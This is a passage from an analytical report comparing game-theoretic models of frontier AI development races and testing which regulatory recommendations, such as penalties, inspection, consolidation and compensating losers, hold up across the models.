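Adding competitors makes safety harder to sustain in most of the models. With five developers instead of two, the upper edge rises to 0.94 for a large population of imitators and 0.87 for strategic players who trust one another. The models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the same result. The results agree because the payoffs in all of these models give the winner a large advantage.

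Reducing the number of firms is a less certain remedy. At a setback probability of 0.8, merging five firms into two would make safety achievable for strategic players and likely for imitators drawn from a large population. At 0.6, the merger would change neither prediction, because even two firms are unsafe at that risk. If imitators copy only the rivals in their own race, merging firms would not help at any setback probability, because the threshold for safety is about 1 however many firms there are.

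Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The race models contain no customers who would pay higher prices and no politics in which a dominant firm could abuse its power, so we can't use them to weigh those harms against the gain in safety.

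### Make the race more transparent

The models treat what outsiders know about a company's conduct (whether it is skipping precautions) very differently from what they know about its capability (how close it is to winning).

Detecting unsafe conduct helps in Han and colleagues' long race, where market income matters more than the prize. If companies are either always safe or always unsafe, and no one detects unsafe conduct, safety spreads through a large population only when the setback probability is above 0.64. If outsiders detect half of all unsafe rounds, safety spreads at any setback probability. For two strategic players who choose once, detection lowers the setback probability at which both can stay safe from 0.58 to 0.17. Detection works through payoffs in both cases, because a company loses its sales when outsiders catch it. In the short race, detection does almost nothing unless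 the penalty is larger than lost sales.

Knowledge of capabilities can raise the danger in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on. With full enmity, this knowledge adds about 17 percentage points to the average chance of disaster for two teams but only about 3 for five, because a race among five is usually close and careless teams can expect that without knowing capabilities.

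In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness about internal capabilities makes restraint easier, because a firm that sees a rival pull ahead can respond. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once and can't punish a rival for its choice. Capability also means something different in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that has agreed to keep pace with safety research breaks the agreement by becoming too capable, so rivals check its conduct by measuring its capability.

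A regulator can favour inspecting how companies behave under any of these models. Publishing which company is ahead is riskier while companies are racing without an agreement, but it becomes useful once they have agreed on a pace. Evaluators inside a company could report whether it follows its safety procedures without revealing how good its next AI system is.

### Protect the laggards

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether competitors who fall behind can be protected from the temptation to catch up through risky development. Their experiment gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely, and they did not test any protection.

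The payoffs give the proposal more support. Suppose the winner has to hand part of the prize to the loser, provided the winner avoids a setback:

| Loser's share of the prize | Two strategic players can both be safe from | A large population of imitators becomes safe from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An equal split of profits removes the dilemma zone in both models, except when two developers copy only each other. They respond to who earned more, so any split that leaves the winner ahead still favours unsafe conduct. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the practical effect of profit-sharing as an open question.

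Helping a laggard catch up could backfire. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when two teams have full enmity, narrowing the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%, because the leader has to cut more corners to stay ahead. Making it less bad to lose, which is a different policy, lowers the chance of disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, catching up is harmless because only the leader's capability creates danger, and under their pacing strategy the follower races while the leader holds back. Before subsidising whoever is behind, a regulator would have to know whether danger comes from a close race or from the most advanced system. The regulator could offer compensation for losing without knowing this.

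### Wait for a warning shot

Some people hope that a serious but survivable accident will frighten developers into caution. Developers who imitate each other would respond to it only if they saw the careless company do badly and copied someone else. They would learn little from a near miss that did the company no harm.

Planners can learn more from one event. Suppose a company thinks the risk of a setback is equally likely to be 1% or 30% per race. After seeing one setback in one race, it would be 97% confident in the higher figure. If it instead saw five unsafe firms finish without a setback, its confidence in the higher figure would fall from 50% to 15%. A long quiet period before the first accident could therefore do considerable harm.

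Learning the risk may still not change what developers do. If an accident raised every developer's estimate of the setback probability from 0.2 to 0.6, each would still earn more by cutting corners (1.2 instead of 1 against a safe rival). The advice to regulators would change, because 0.2 is in the innovation zone and 0.6 is in the dilemma zone. Such an accident could therefore improve safety by persuading governments to act. Tan's model gives a more pessimistic result, because the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether players race.

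Another open question in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* is how developers respond to highly publicised failures. The training pauses of 2026 suggest that companies do respond, at least for some weeks.

### Broker an agreement

Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Whether an agreement needs penalties depends on the probability of a setback. Above 0.67, a mediator who builds trust may be enough for two strategic developers. Between 0.33 and 0.67, in a one-off race, each would break a promise that carries no penalty. Promises don't affect imitators' choices at any setback probability, so an agreement can change their behaviour only by changing what they earn.

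A penalty for unsafe conduct works in all the models, but the necessary size varies. These are the minimum expected penalties at a setback probability of 0.6:

| Two developers in each race | Penalty needed for safety |
|---|---|
| Strategic players who trust each other | 0.2 |
| Imitators in a large population | 0.4 |
| Strategic players who expect the worst | 0.6 |
| Imitators who copy only each other | 1.2 |

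A regulator who doesn't know which row is right can make safety the better choice, whatever the rival does, by setting the expected penalty above 1.2. With five developers in one race, the threshold is 3, because a lone cheat can take the whole prize. These are expected values, so if inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be twice as large. The regulator also has to be able to collect it from the prize or the company's other assets.

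Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that brokers matter most when the danger is moderate. If the risk is low and an extra condition on how firms discount future profits holds, two firms that start level at the safety limit race forever in every equilibrium. At high risk, no equilibrium has them racing forever, even without a treaty. At moderate risk, the same two firms might race or hold back, so a broker could influence which they do.

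### How much depends on selection intensity and mutation?

With only two strategies, neither parameter affects which one prevails, but population size can. Antal and colleagues give a formula for the population size at which the prevailing strategy changes. In the baseline race with a setback probability of 0.82, unsafe development prevails among seven or fewer developers and safety among eight or more.

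How often a population is unsafe depends heavily on the selection intensity and the mutation rate. When five developers race in pairs at a setback probability of 0.9, where safety prevails, they are unsafe 7% of the time with rare mutation and a selection intensity of 0.1. Lowering the selection intensity to 0.01, so that payoffs matter less, raises this to 43%. If the intensity stays at 0.1 but one review in ten ends in a random choice of strategy, an average of 23% of the developers are unsafe, and at least one is unsafe 44% of the time. A race can therefore be dangerous even where safety prevails, if one careless developer could do great damage.

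Adding strategies makes the problem worse, because the mutation rate can then change which ones do well. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) derives different conditions for success at low and high mutation rates. When mutation is rare, a strategy has to do well against the others one at a time. When mutation is frequent, all the strategies are about equally common, so a strategy has to do well against an even mixture of them. These results require a large population and very weak selection, so they are hard to apply to five companies.

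Fernández Domingos and Han find that the ranking of the four strategies in their model of the laboratory race is stable for selection intensities above 1 and a wide range of mutation rates. Under strong selection, unsafe play drops suddenly once the maximum risk exceeds about 60%, but this sudden drop disappears at the much noisier settings that fit real players best. If companies' choices are as noisy as those players', a regulator who raises the penalty for unsafe conduct just past a threshold should expect only a small improvement.

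### The numbers nobody has measured

None of these models takes its speed factor or setback probability from measurements of frontier AI development. The edges move a good deal with the speed factor:

| Speed factor | Lower edge | Two strategic players can be safe from | Large population of imitators becomes safe from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

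Making safe development almost as fast as careless development doesn't remove the dilemma, because being slightly faster still wins the whole prize. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger rises in proportion to a firm's distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

If a six-week pause like Anthropic's were the only time a careful company lost to precautions in a year, it would do 46 weeks of work while a careless one did 52. That gives a speed factor of roughly 1.13 and a lower edge of 0.12. The true speed factor could be higher, because real precautions also take up staff and computing power, or lower, because some may save time by preventing failures.

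The setback probability is harder to estimate. No leading company has yet lost all its winnings to an AI disaster, but five companies over three years give only 15 company-years of evidence. That record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual risk of up to 18% per company. It is also weak evidence about the risk from future models that can do more damage.

A regulator can sometimes decide without precise numbers. If a disaster would do 99 times as much harm to the public as to the developer, the lower edge is below 1% at every speed factor. The regulator then has to judge whether the risk exceeds 1% and whether the harm would be that large. Both questions are hard, but neither depends on how companies learn.

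In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, the modellers acknowledge that work on AI races has concentrated on races where the winner takes all and neglected the social setting, including users' trust and pressure from institutions. They don't list the imitation rule or the size of the population among the gaps. Han and colleagues also wrote in their baseline paper that discovered misconduct might lengthen a race, and that reaching AGI might require combining the results of several races. Both changes would weaken the link between cutting corners today and winning the final prize.

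| Recommendation | What it rests on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate above the lower edge | Payoffs | Yes, but harm to outsiders lowers the edge |
| Leave developers alone at very high risk | Imitation and a large population | No |
| Beware of over-regulation | Counting only developers' payoffs | Only if outsiders' expected losses are small |
| Reduce the number of competitors | Payoffs | Mostly, but it has no effect on imitators who copy only rivals in their own race |
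| Inspect safety conduct | Payoffs | Yes, if getting caught costs enough |
| Publish companies' capabilities | Whether rivals can respond | Helps under an agreement, can hurt without one |
| Compensate the loser | Payoffs | Yes, except for two developers who copy only each other |
| Help laggards catch up | Where the danger comes from | Depends on the model |
| Wait for a warning shot | How developers learn | No |
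| Broker an agreement without penalties | Strategic players who trust each other | Only at high risk |
| Set large penalties for unsafe conduct | Payoffs | Yes |
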